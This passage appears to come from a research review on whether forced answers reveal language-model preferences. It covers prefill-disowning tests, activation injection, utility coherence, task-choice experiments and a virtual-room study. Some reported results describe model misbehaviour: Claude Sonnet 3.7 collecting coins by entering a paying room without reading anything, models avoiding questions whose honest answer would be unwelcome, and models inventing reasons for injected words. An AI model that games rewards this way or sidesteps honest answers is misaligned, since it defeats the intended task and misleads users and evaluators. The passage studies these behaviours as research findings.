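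Even in Opus, whether the model says it stands by a text is only weakly related to its preference. The odds that it would disown a text were 1.7 times as high when the text opposed its usual choice as when the text supported it. For example, if it disowned 20% of supporting texts, it would disown about 30% of opposing ones. The same ratio for resistance was 32.4, so checking whether a model returns to its choice is a much more sensitive test of preference than asking whether it stands by the answer.

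### What this supports about forced answers

For the stable questions, the model's return to its earlier choice is good evidence of a disposition. The model first picked the same option under several insistence prompts, then often came back to it after text that favored the other option, so the wording of one prompt can't explain the pattern. A word association or a habit of choosing by position might explain it, since the same two options appear each time, usually in the same order. The question might also evoke the same character whenever someone asks it.

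The baseline answer was also forced, because every phrasing in the filter insisted on a choice. In the version with an earlier answer, the user insists again before the model replies, so a return to the baseline answer partly repeats the method that produced it. The other two versions are more independent of that method, because the model has to break off from a text already under way.

The study shows that some forced answers reflect dispositions and that leading prefills can override those dispositions. It didn't test how a model that would otherwise decline answers after a neutral prefill, which contains no option for the model to resist. None of the inserted texts were neutral, and the filter removed the questions on which models kept giving disclaimers.

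### A prefilled word and a planted intention

When a model says it didn't mean a word that was written for it, its answer may be based on how poorly the word fits the conversation, or on some trace of what it was going to say. In the second case, a follow-up question could reveal something about the moment before the forced answer that the transcript doesn't show. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tried to distinguish these two explanations in Claude models.

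In a test from Anthropic's *Signs of introspection in large language models* (2025), a researcher shows Claude Opus 4.1 a sentence about a painting that hangs crookedly on a wall, asks which word comes to mind, and prefills the reply with "bread". The researcher then asks whether Claude meant to say that or it was an accident. Claude typically apologises and says it was an accident.

Lindsey then reran the conversation with one change inside the model. As a model reads, it computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for each token at each of its layers. To find a pattern that stands for bread, Lindsey recorded the activations just before the reply to "Tell me about bread" and subtracted their average over 100 other words:

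v(bread) = a(bread) − average of a(w) over the other words w.

He added a multiple of this pattern to the activations on the tokens of the painting sentence, before the prefilled word:

h′ = h + k · v(bread),

where h is the original activation and k sets the strength. The words in the conversation stayed the same, but the model now carried a trace of bread from before its reply. Claude then accepted "bread" as intentional and made up a reason, a short story in which bread came after the crooked painting.

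Lindsey repeated this with 50 random pairs of sentence and word and measured how often the model apologised or called the word an accident. Injecting the matching word made apologies less frequent. As a control, he injected a random other word to check that the disturbance alone didn't cause the effect. He also tried injecting the matching word only on the tokens of the follow-up question, after the prefill, and this did not produce a similar drop. Whether the model disowns the forced word therefore depends on activations from before that word.

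The effect was strongest in Opus 4 and 4.1, and many of the other Claude models showed it to a lesser degree. This comparison uses each model's best combination of layer and strength, which tends to make the results look stronger. Lindsey also reports a separate test, without a prefill, in which models had to notice and name an injected concept. Opus 4.1 succeeded in only about 20% of those trials, even at the best settings, though it raised no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. That rate doesn't apply to the prefill test, which worked best at an earlier layer and probably uses a different mechanism.

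Lindsey describes these abilities as highly unreliable. The prefill test used a single prompt, and nothing like an injected concept occurs in normal use. The result also has a simpler possible explanation, which is that injecting the concept of bread into the model's activations for the sentence may make "bread" seem a more natural reply when the model looks back, even if it never stored anything like an intention. Lindsey checked that the model could still copy out the sentence, so the injection had not just replaced what it read, but he allows for a range of possibilities between rereading the text and consulting an earlier plan.

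### Swapping a stored plan

*From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) reports a related test on Llama 3.1 70B that used activations from real prompts instead of an artificial pattern. The test paired open requests, such as "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting", with requests about a specific topic, such as haggis. Across 50 replies to each open request, the chat model's topics varied much less than the base model's. G. and Lindsey conclude that the chat model settles on a topic before it writes its first word.

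The researchers told Llama to answer and then report whether someone had prefilled the start of its answer. Llama stores the results of its computations on the user's message and reuses them as it writes. The researchers replaced these stored results with ones from the paired request. When Llama had freely chosen a food, swapping in the results from the haggis request could make it report a prefill that had never happened. The swap worked in all eight subject areas when started at some point in the reply, but in only five when started at the first word.

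In the five areas where short prefills reliably triggered a report, Llama initially put the probability that its answer was prefilled between 0.56 and 0.99. The reverse swap, which made the stored results match the inserted topic, lowered that probability to below 0.01 in four areas and to 0.16 in the fifth. It worked even after Llama had finished its answer and was about to give its verdict. So when asked, Llama seems to compare what it wrote with what the request had led it to plan.

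This is better evidence than a model's own explanation, but it concerns topics rather than preferences. A model may plan to write about pizza without liking it. G. and Lindsey also warn that a model's behaviour after a prefill differs from its natural behaviour. The model's next words became less predictable when the prefill departed from the planned topic, which is a reason for caution even when the inserted words seem harmless.

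In other work on injected concepts, *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) found that large open models can detect that something is wrong without reliably identifying what. They often guess common, concrete words such as "apple". If the same holds for forced answers, "I didn't mean to say that" could be accurate even when the model's account of what it meant to say is invented. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, by Macar, Yang and colleagues, reports that detection is strongest when the model is speaking as a trained assistant. But the forum post *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* reports no effect by Lindsey's strict definition, so the effect may not appear in every large model.

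### A similar test for forced preferences

Lindsey suggests extending the method to preferences. One such test could start with a question about tea and coffee that a model normally answers with a disclaimer. Suppose the neutral prefill "I would choose" usually leads it to tea. The researcher would write the whole answer, "I would choose tea" in some runs and "I would choose coffee" in others, and then ask whether the model meant to say that. The useful measure is the difference

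G = P(accepts "tea") − P(accepts "coffee").

Neither rate means much alone, because a trained disclaimer would make the model disown both answers and a habit of agreeing would make it accept both. If the model accepts tea in 30% of runs and coffee in 5%, G is 25 percentage points, which suggests a leaning towards tea even though the model disowns most of the answers. If it disowns nearly all of them, G will be near zero whether or not it has a leaning.

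In the second part, the researcher would change the activations before the answer. This would require a pattern for leaning towards tea, not just for the word "tea", because the question already mentions both drinks. The pattern could be the average difference in activations between runs in which the model goes on to pick tea and runs in which it picks coffee. The table shows what to expect if the follow-up answer depends on a stored leaning.

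| Change before the answer | Model already leaned towards tea | Model had no leaning |
|---|---|---|
| None | Accepts "tea" more often than "coffee" | Accepts both about equally often |
| Add a leaning towards coffee | Accepts "coffee" more often | Accepts "coffee" more often |
| Remove any leaning towards tea | Accepts "tea" less often | Little change |

Adding a leaning, as Lindsey did with the concept of bread, can show that the model uses its earlier activations, but not that a preference was there beforehand, since the prediction is the same in both columns. Removing a leaning is more informative. The researcher would also need Lindsey's controls, injecting an unrelated leaning in some runs and the right one too late in others.

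Where the leaning first appears also matters. If it is already in the activations on the question, before any prefill, the forced answer probably drew on something that the disclaimer would have hidden. If it appears only on the words "I would choose", the prefill may have created it, and the model could still sincerely claim the answer as its own afterwards. Researchers can check this in open-weight models, where they can read and change the activations, but only Anthropic can do so for Claude.

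## Whether forced choices predict what models do

If a model is disposed to favour tea, its forced answers should help predict its other choices, including those it makes when nobody insists. The easiest test to pass is whether the model's forced choices are consistent with one another. A harder test is whether they match what the model does when it is free to do something else.

### Coherent choices and where they can come from

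*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) gave models forced choices between outcomes such as receiving a kayak and a 10% fall in global poverty. It reported that the choices were stable when repeated and could be represented by a utility function, which gives each outcome a number so that the model tends to choose the outcome with the higher number. The choices were also transitive, meaning a model that picks tea over coffee and coffee over water also picks tea over water. More capable models had stronger and more coherent preferences.

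Coherent choices rule out random answering. Three drinks make three pairs, so there are eight possible sets of choices. Two of the eight are cycles, such as choosing tea over coffee, coffee over juice, and juice over tea. A model that chose at random would therefore produce a cycle for about a quarter of all groups of three drinks.

However, coherence doesn't show what produced the choices. Suppose a model always picks the drink with the longer name. It picks coffee over water and water over tea, its choices never form a cycle, and a utility function that counts letters fits them perfectly. Or suppose a researcher always lists the drinks alphabetically and the model always picks the first. It then ranks coffee above juice, juice above tea and tea above water. If more capable models follow such rules more reliably, coherence could rise with capability even if no model has a preference.

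### Improving one option step by step

A more demanding test changes an option and checks whether the model's choices change accordingly. *Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) took outcomes from *Utility Engineering* and used Claude Opus 4.6 to write three worse and three better versions of each. The versions differ in the quality or magnitude of one property, for example from a poor generator to an excellent one. Each outcome and its six versions form a seven-step ladder, and 100 ladders remained after checks by people and GPT-5.5.

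The researchers compared every version with the same 30 outside statements, 20 times each, with half of the trials in each order. This resembles the small-improvement test for indifference, but with seven grades of the same option. If pₜ is how often the model picks version t over a given statement, a coherent model should satisfy

p₁ ≤ p₂ ≤ … ≤ p₇.

Each model produced 3,000 such curves. On average, only 59.5% of them never fell, although models picked the better version 97.3% of the time when they compared two directly. The table shows the models tested both with and without reasoning. The last two columns give the share of curves with a statistically significant trend across the seven versions.

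| Model | Never falls, reasoning off | Never falls, reasoning on | Significant trend, off | Significant trend, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% | 86.1% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% | 82.3% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% | 77.2% | 66.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% | 63.5% | 58.0% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% | 89.6% | 74.3% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% | 79.1% | 75.8% |

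Ajayi and colleagues conclude that earlier work overstated how coherent models are. They also find that coherence does not rise steadily with capability, since GPT-5.4 Mini did better than the full GPT-5.4 in both settings. In five of the six models, reasoning raised the share of curves that never fell.

The gain from reasoning is hard to interpret because a completely flat curve also passes. A model that always picks option A chooses each version in half of the trials, since the researchers reverse the order for the other half. Its curve is therefore 0.5 at every step, and it scores 100% regardless of what the options are, though it would fail the direct comparisons and show no trend. Flat curves can also be reasonable, as when a model prefers the end of a war to any generator, however good. Opus had the highest pass rate, but its average curve was notably flat and it had the fewest significant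 trends. Reasoning reduced the share of significant trends in all six models, so some of its benefit may come from flatter curves.

The test can also be too strict. For the base version of GLM-4.5, the researchers used the model's probabilities instead of counting its choices, so even a tiny dip counted as a failure. Only 10.1% of its curves passed, although 87.4% had a significant trend.

A ladder is better evidence than transitivity because an irrelevant feature, such as the length of a name, is unlikely to change in the same direction at every step. But a model that favours whichever description sounds more positive would do well on many ladders. The statements are also only descriptions, and nothing happens after the model picks one.

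### Choosing a task and then doing it

In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) made 20 models from ten providers carry out what they chose. The models ranged from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In every trial, the model wrote A or B on the first line of its reply and then started on that option.

The first experiment offered a shorter version of a task and a longer version with twice as many items, such as sorting 20 words or 40. Three kinds of task were tedious (alphabetical sorting, converting temperatures and writing Roman numerals) and three were creative (crossword clues, metaphors and joke expansions of acronyms).

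In the second experiment, models chose which of two questions to answer. The researchers selected 180 questions from Quora, in nine categories, and added 20 "leisure" questions. They created the leisure questions by letting models write about any topic they chose, then having Llama 3.3 70B infer what question might have prompted each text. Llama turned one text about fungi into a question about why scientists find fungi so special.

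The third experiment used 180 tasks from GDPval, OpenAI's collection of realistic work from different occupations. The software cut replies off after 300 tokens to save money, but the models were not told this before they chose.

For the questions and the work tasks, the researchers gave each option a score β and separated it from the model's position bias, α:

log(P(first) / P(second)) = β_first − β_second + α.

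They converted the scores to the Elo scale, where a lead of D points corresponds to a probability of

P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)).

The order of the options strongly affected the models' choices. On the work tasks, Llama 3.3 70B favoured the first option by 964 points, or odds of about 257 to 1, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 favoured the second by 639, or about 40 to 1. Models that could reason had an average bias of about 100 points in either direction, compared with 417 for the others. The reported preferences exclude this effect.

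### What the models chose

Nearly every model favoured the leisure questions, often by hundreds of points. Requests to explain a concept or solve a technical problem came next. Product recommendations and ethical judgments scored low for all 20 models. The highest- and lowest-scoring categories were typically more than 600 points apart, so a model would pick the higher-scoring one about 97% of the time.

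The researchers also estimated the effect of single features while holding the others constant. The last column gives their scores as the chance that a model picks a question with the feature over an otherwise equal one without it.

| Feature of the question | Effect in Elo points | Chance of being picked |
|---|---|---|
| An answer could be very helpful | +204 | 76% |
| An answer carries a high risk of harm | −120 | 33% |
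| An honest answer would be unwelcome | −310 | 14% |
| The question is obscene | −463 | 7% |

Wang and colleagues call the third effect covert sycophancy, because the models avoid a question instead of flattering the person who asked it. They didn't test whether the same models give evasive answers when asked such a question on its own. The labels are also uncertain, since each model labelled the questions used to estimate its own preferences. Scores based on these labels correlated at only 0.64 with scores based on the labels most models agreed on.

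The low scores for ethical judgments and recommendations may arise because these questions ask for the model's view. A model that would ordinarily answer them with a disclaimer can avoid them here by picking the other question. If so, the forced choice reveals a disposition to decline to give a view.

On the work tasks, models favoured professional, scientific and technical services and scored real estate lowest. Their rankings of industries were less alike than their rankings of question categories, with a median rank correlation between two models of 0.53 for industries and 0.79 for question categories.

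In the first experiment, models picked the shorter version more often when the task was tedious than when it was creative, even after the researchers controlled for output length. The difference was larger in more capable models. Its correlation with capability was 0.83 among the nine models that always reason and 0.58 among the nine that do not, though the second correlation could be due to chance (p = 0.10).

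The researchers interpret this as an aversion to tedium, but it could also be caution about mistakes. The prompt required the models to sort without showing any working, which leaves more room for error with 160 words than with 80, while a metaphor has no correct answer. A model trying to answer correctly would therefore also choose the shorter list. Giving the models a sorting program would help separate the two explanations, because the long list would then be as easy to get right as the short one.

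More capable models also produced fewer cycles when choosing between questions (a correlation of −0.67) and had stronger preferences (0.51). This agrees with *Utility Engineering*. It seems to conflict with Ajayi and colleagues, but a model can avoid cycles among fixed options and still respond unevenly when one of them improves. Position bias explains some of the trend, since the researchers randomised the order of the options and a model that often picks the first one will contradict itself across pairs. When they left out the models with the strongest position bias, the correlation for questions weakened slightly to −0.60. For work tasks it was −0.25, which is indistinguishable from zero with 13 models.

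### What is at stake for the model

Economists often pay people according to their choices because someone who says she would take a gamble may refuse it when her own money is at risk. A real payoff gives her a reason to choose what she actually prefers. Wang and colleagues argue that their design works the same way, with the task in place of money.

A payoff works with people because the experimenter already knows that they want money. But having to sort 80 words after choosing that task is a drawback for a model only if it would rather not sort words, which is what the experiment is meant to test. The model also writes the letter and does the task in one reply, so it may do the task only because it is continuing the text it has begun.

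A payoff for a model would have to change its behaviour beyond the choice itself, for example by making it work more carefully so that it could then answer a question it likes. According to Wang and colleagues, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tried to improve models' performance by using their preferences as incentives and found no reliable effect. Either the measured preferences are too weak to motivate anything, or models don't treat a promised task as a reward.

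Requiring the model to do the work still has advantages. A disclaimer about having no opinions is a less natural reply to a request to pick a task than to a survey question. The researcher can also see whether the model does the task it picked. But the choice was forced, because the prompts offered no third option. A model that would have chosen neither task had to pick one, and its choice counted as a preference.

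### Adding a way to opt out

Scores from forced choices have no natural zero. Adding 500 points to every option's score would leave the probabilities unchanged, because they depend only on the differences between scores. A score of −310 therefore doesn't mean that a model would refuse a question if it could, and the highest-scoring task may only be the one it dislikes least.

Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026), in *Social Priors*, solved this by adding the option of doing nothing and fixing its utility at zero. The model would usually rather do a task with positive utility than skip it. In their main experiment, they trained copies of Qwen3 32B on invented documents about people who use AI systems. Most users want to help others in one set of documents and to exploit them in another. They then tested whether the training had changed which tasks the models preferred.

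The researchers used the forced choice from *AI Revealed Preferences* with 60 creative and tedious tasks. Each task's description varied only in who would benefit: the user, a third party, the model itself or nobody. In another version, the model could choose freely. They corrected for position and tedium. Converting their utilities into probabilities gives the following results.

| Choice | Original model | Model trained on exploitative users |
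|---|---|---|
| Helping the user over helping a third party | 83% | 54% |
| Helping the user over benefiting itself | 94% | 71% |
| Helping the user over a task that benefits nobody | 95% | 80% |

The model trained on text describing users as exploitative hardly favoured them over third parties. All the trained models, including the one trained on text about kind users, also gave every type of task a lower utility than the original model did. A ranking without a zero point would not have shown this general fall.

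But the zero is only as reliable as the model's use of the opt-out option. Developers train assistants to do what users ask, so a model may rarely opt out even if it is indifferent to the work, just as another may pick "it depends" out of habit. Kumar and colleagues also measured the choice from first-token probabilities, before the model had done any work. They told the model in the prompt that it would have to complete the task, but the measurement didn't depend on it doing so. The menu mass was 1.000 for every model.

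Anthropic has published its models' task preferences in the system cards for Claude 4, Claude Mythos and Claude Opus 4.6. Wang and colleagues note that these reports cover only Claude models and five features of a task: whether it is harmless, helpful, difficult or urgent, and how much agency it gives the model. It would be useful to add who benefits from the task, how tedious it is and what type of work it involves, since each affected choices in the other two studies.

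*Social Priors* also tested the trained models in other situations, and the results partly agree with the forced choices. In a simulated fishery, five models shared a lake and could talk to one another. Each group included one model trained on exploitative users. That model caught 23.3 tons on average in the first month, while the others took the sustainable share of 10, and all 15 groups ran out of fish before the simulation ended. Its large catch and its low preference for helping users both fit a model that has become less considerate.

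The same model's answers to direct requests match its forced choices less closely. On a scale from 0 (refusal) to 1 (direct help), it scored 0.79 on harmless requests, slightly less than the original's 0.87. On malicious requests it scored 0.27, compared with 0.03 for the original. The model with the weakest preference for helping users was therefore the most willing to help malicious ones. A single utility for "helping the user" can't predict both results, because it averages over users whom the model treats differently.

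Stated trust did not reliably predict behavior either. On a questionnaire, the model trained on exploitative users expressed much less trust in people than the other trained models did. But in a game where it could send money to a stranger, who might return some, it sent more than the original model. When the researchers repeated the experiment with another model, OLMo 3.1 32B, the version trained on exploitative users sent less than the original OLMo.

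### Where models go in a virtual environment

In all these experiments, the model picks between two options by answering with a letter. Tagliabue and Dung (2025), in *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, gave Claude models more freedom. They first asked each model open questions, such as what it would most like to talk about. Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 most often mentioned consciousness and understanding, while Sonnet 3.7 often mentioned AI and creativity.

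The researchers then placed the model in a virtual building with four rooms, each containing 20 letters. The letters in one room were about interests the model had stated. The others contained coding problems, repetitive tasks, and criticism of the model. After touring all four rooms, the model could enter a room, read a letter, return to the hallway, or wait and think. It could therefore decline every room, and Opus 4 spent a large share of its time waiting and writing about what it had read.

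Each model had ten sessions in each of three conditions. In the first, moving around was free. In the second, entering the room with the favoured topics cost 20 coins, the coding and repetitive rooms 10, and the room with criticism 2. In the third, entering the room with criticism earned 20 coins, the coding and repetitive rooms 10, and the favoured room 2. The table compares the average number of letters about stated interests with the number containing criticism.

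| Model | Free movement | Favoured room costs most | Criticism pays most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 4.6 and 2.0 | 6.0 and 4.0 | 3.6 and 3.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 9.8 and 2.3 | 3.8 and 3.6 | 2.5 and 4.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | about 2.6 and 2.4 | 3.3 and 2.8 | 2.3 and 5.8 |

(The approximate figure is calculated from the 26% of letters that Sonnet 3.7 read in that room.)

When movement was free, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 behaved as their stated interests would predict. Sonnet 4 started in the favoured room in all ten sessions. Sonnet 3.7 spread its reading almost evenly over the four rooms, so its stated interests predicted very little.

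Models' behaviour differed most clearly from their stated preferences when rewards were available. Sonnet 4 continued to say that it preferred philosophical topics but read more criticism once doing so earned coins. Sonnet 3.7 repeatedly entered and left the highest-paying room without reading anything, collecting an average of 1,150 coins per session. Opus 4 still read slightly more about its interests, but in one session it decided to stop visiting rooms because it considered its pursuit of coins hypocritical.

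Two of the models kept choosing the favoured room about a quarter of the time or more despite a tenfold difference in price, which Tagliabue and Dung regard as notable. The evidence is weaker than this suggests. The coins had no stated use, and the starting balance of 200 covered ten visits to the most expensive room. A model paid once to enter and could then read all 20 letters. It also learned about the prices only after reading four letters, which still counted towards the totals. Sonnet 4 started 80% of the reward sessions in the favoured room, so the 2.5 letters it read there on average could all have come before the rewards began.

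A second experiment by the same researchers shows that a model's answers can be consistent under one prompt but change when the prompt does. They gave three Claude models and Hermes 3, a version of Llama, a wellbeing questionnaire with 42 statements to rate from 1 to 7. Many other models declined 80% to 100% of the time, so the results come from models less prone to giving disclaimers. Under each prompt, a model's answers to related statements mostly agreed. Totals under the same prompt varied by only about 5 points, but Opus 4's average total rose from 178 to 204 when the prompt also told it to put its reply in a code block.

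The test for consistency was also easy to pass. A model that answered 4, the midpoint, to every statement would be perfectly consistent and score 42 × 4 = 168. In the basic condition, Hermes scored 161, Sonnet 4 scored 170 and Opus 4 scored 178. These totals could come from mostly neutral answers or from high and low ratings that balanced out.

### Inferring a position from assigned writing

PRISM (2024), a method for auditing bias in language models, gives the model a writing task, such as an essay on a political statement, and infers a position from the text instead of asking for a preference. Models often write essays, so this is less likely to produce a disclaimer than asking the model what it believes. The model can also present both sides, which a forced choice does not allow.

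The assignment still influences the result. A model asked for an argument has to produce one, so an essay in favour of free markets may show only which arguments are common in its training text. Röttger and colleagues compared free text with multiple-choice answers and found that the format matters too. To use PRISM as a check on forced answers, a researcher would have to ask for different kinds of text on the same subject, such as a neutral overview, a speech and a short story, and look for a lean that appears in all of them.

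Leaving the subject open removes more of the researcher's influence. When Wang and colleagues told 20 models to write about anything, a classifier labelled 336 of the 400 texts "contemplative", and memory and attention were the most common themes. But what models do when left alone also depends on the tools they have. Given a computer, web access and some "free time", Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often drew mathematical patterns, and GPT-5.4 read news about astronomy.

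### Which forced answers have been checked

The preference for leisure questions has the most direct support from unforced behaviour. The researchers derived those questions from texts that models had written freely, and nearly every model then chose them over questions from real people. But the researchers pooled the texts from all the models, so the result doesn't show that each model's choices match its own writing. The leisure questions were also the only ones written by a model, and their style may have made them more attractive.

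The four-room experiment didn't test forced answers. It compared models' behaviour with interests they had stated in reply to open questions, and the results supported those statements for two models when movement was free. Other comparisons, cited by Wang and colleagues, give reasons for caution. Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025) found a substantial gap between the values models state and their actions, and Huang and colleagues (2026) found that models agree closely in their stated values but often act differently.

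Preferences between states of the world, such as those in *Utility Engineering*, are much harder to check, because a chat model never gets to choose between outcomes like receiving a kayak and a fall in global poverty. The choices between industries and between long and short lists also haven't been compared with unforced behavior, although that would be easy to arrange. A researcher could give a model a folder of 40 mixed tasks, tell it to complete as many as it likes in any order, and record which ones it does first and which it leaves out. If the forced choices reflect a disposition, the ranking they produce should predict that order.

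Forced answers are least tested on questions where the model would otherwise have written a disclaimer. A model that declines to discuss abortion rarely shows a position on it in ordinary conversation, so there is little behaviour to compare with the forced answer. Its leaning could still affect which arguments it puts first in a summary or which sources it selects for a reading list.
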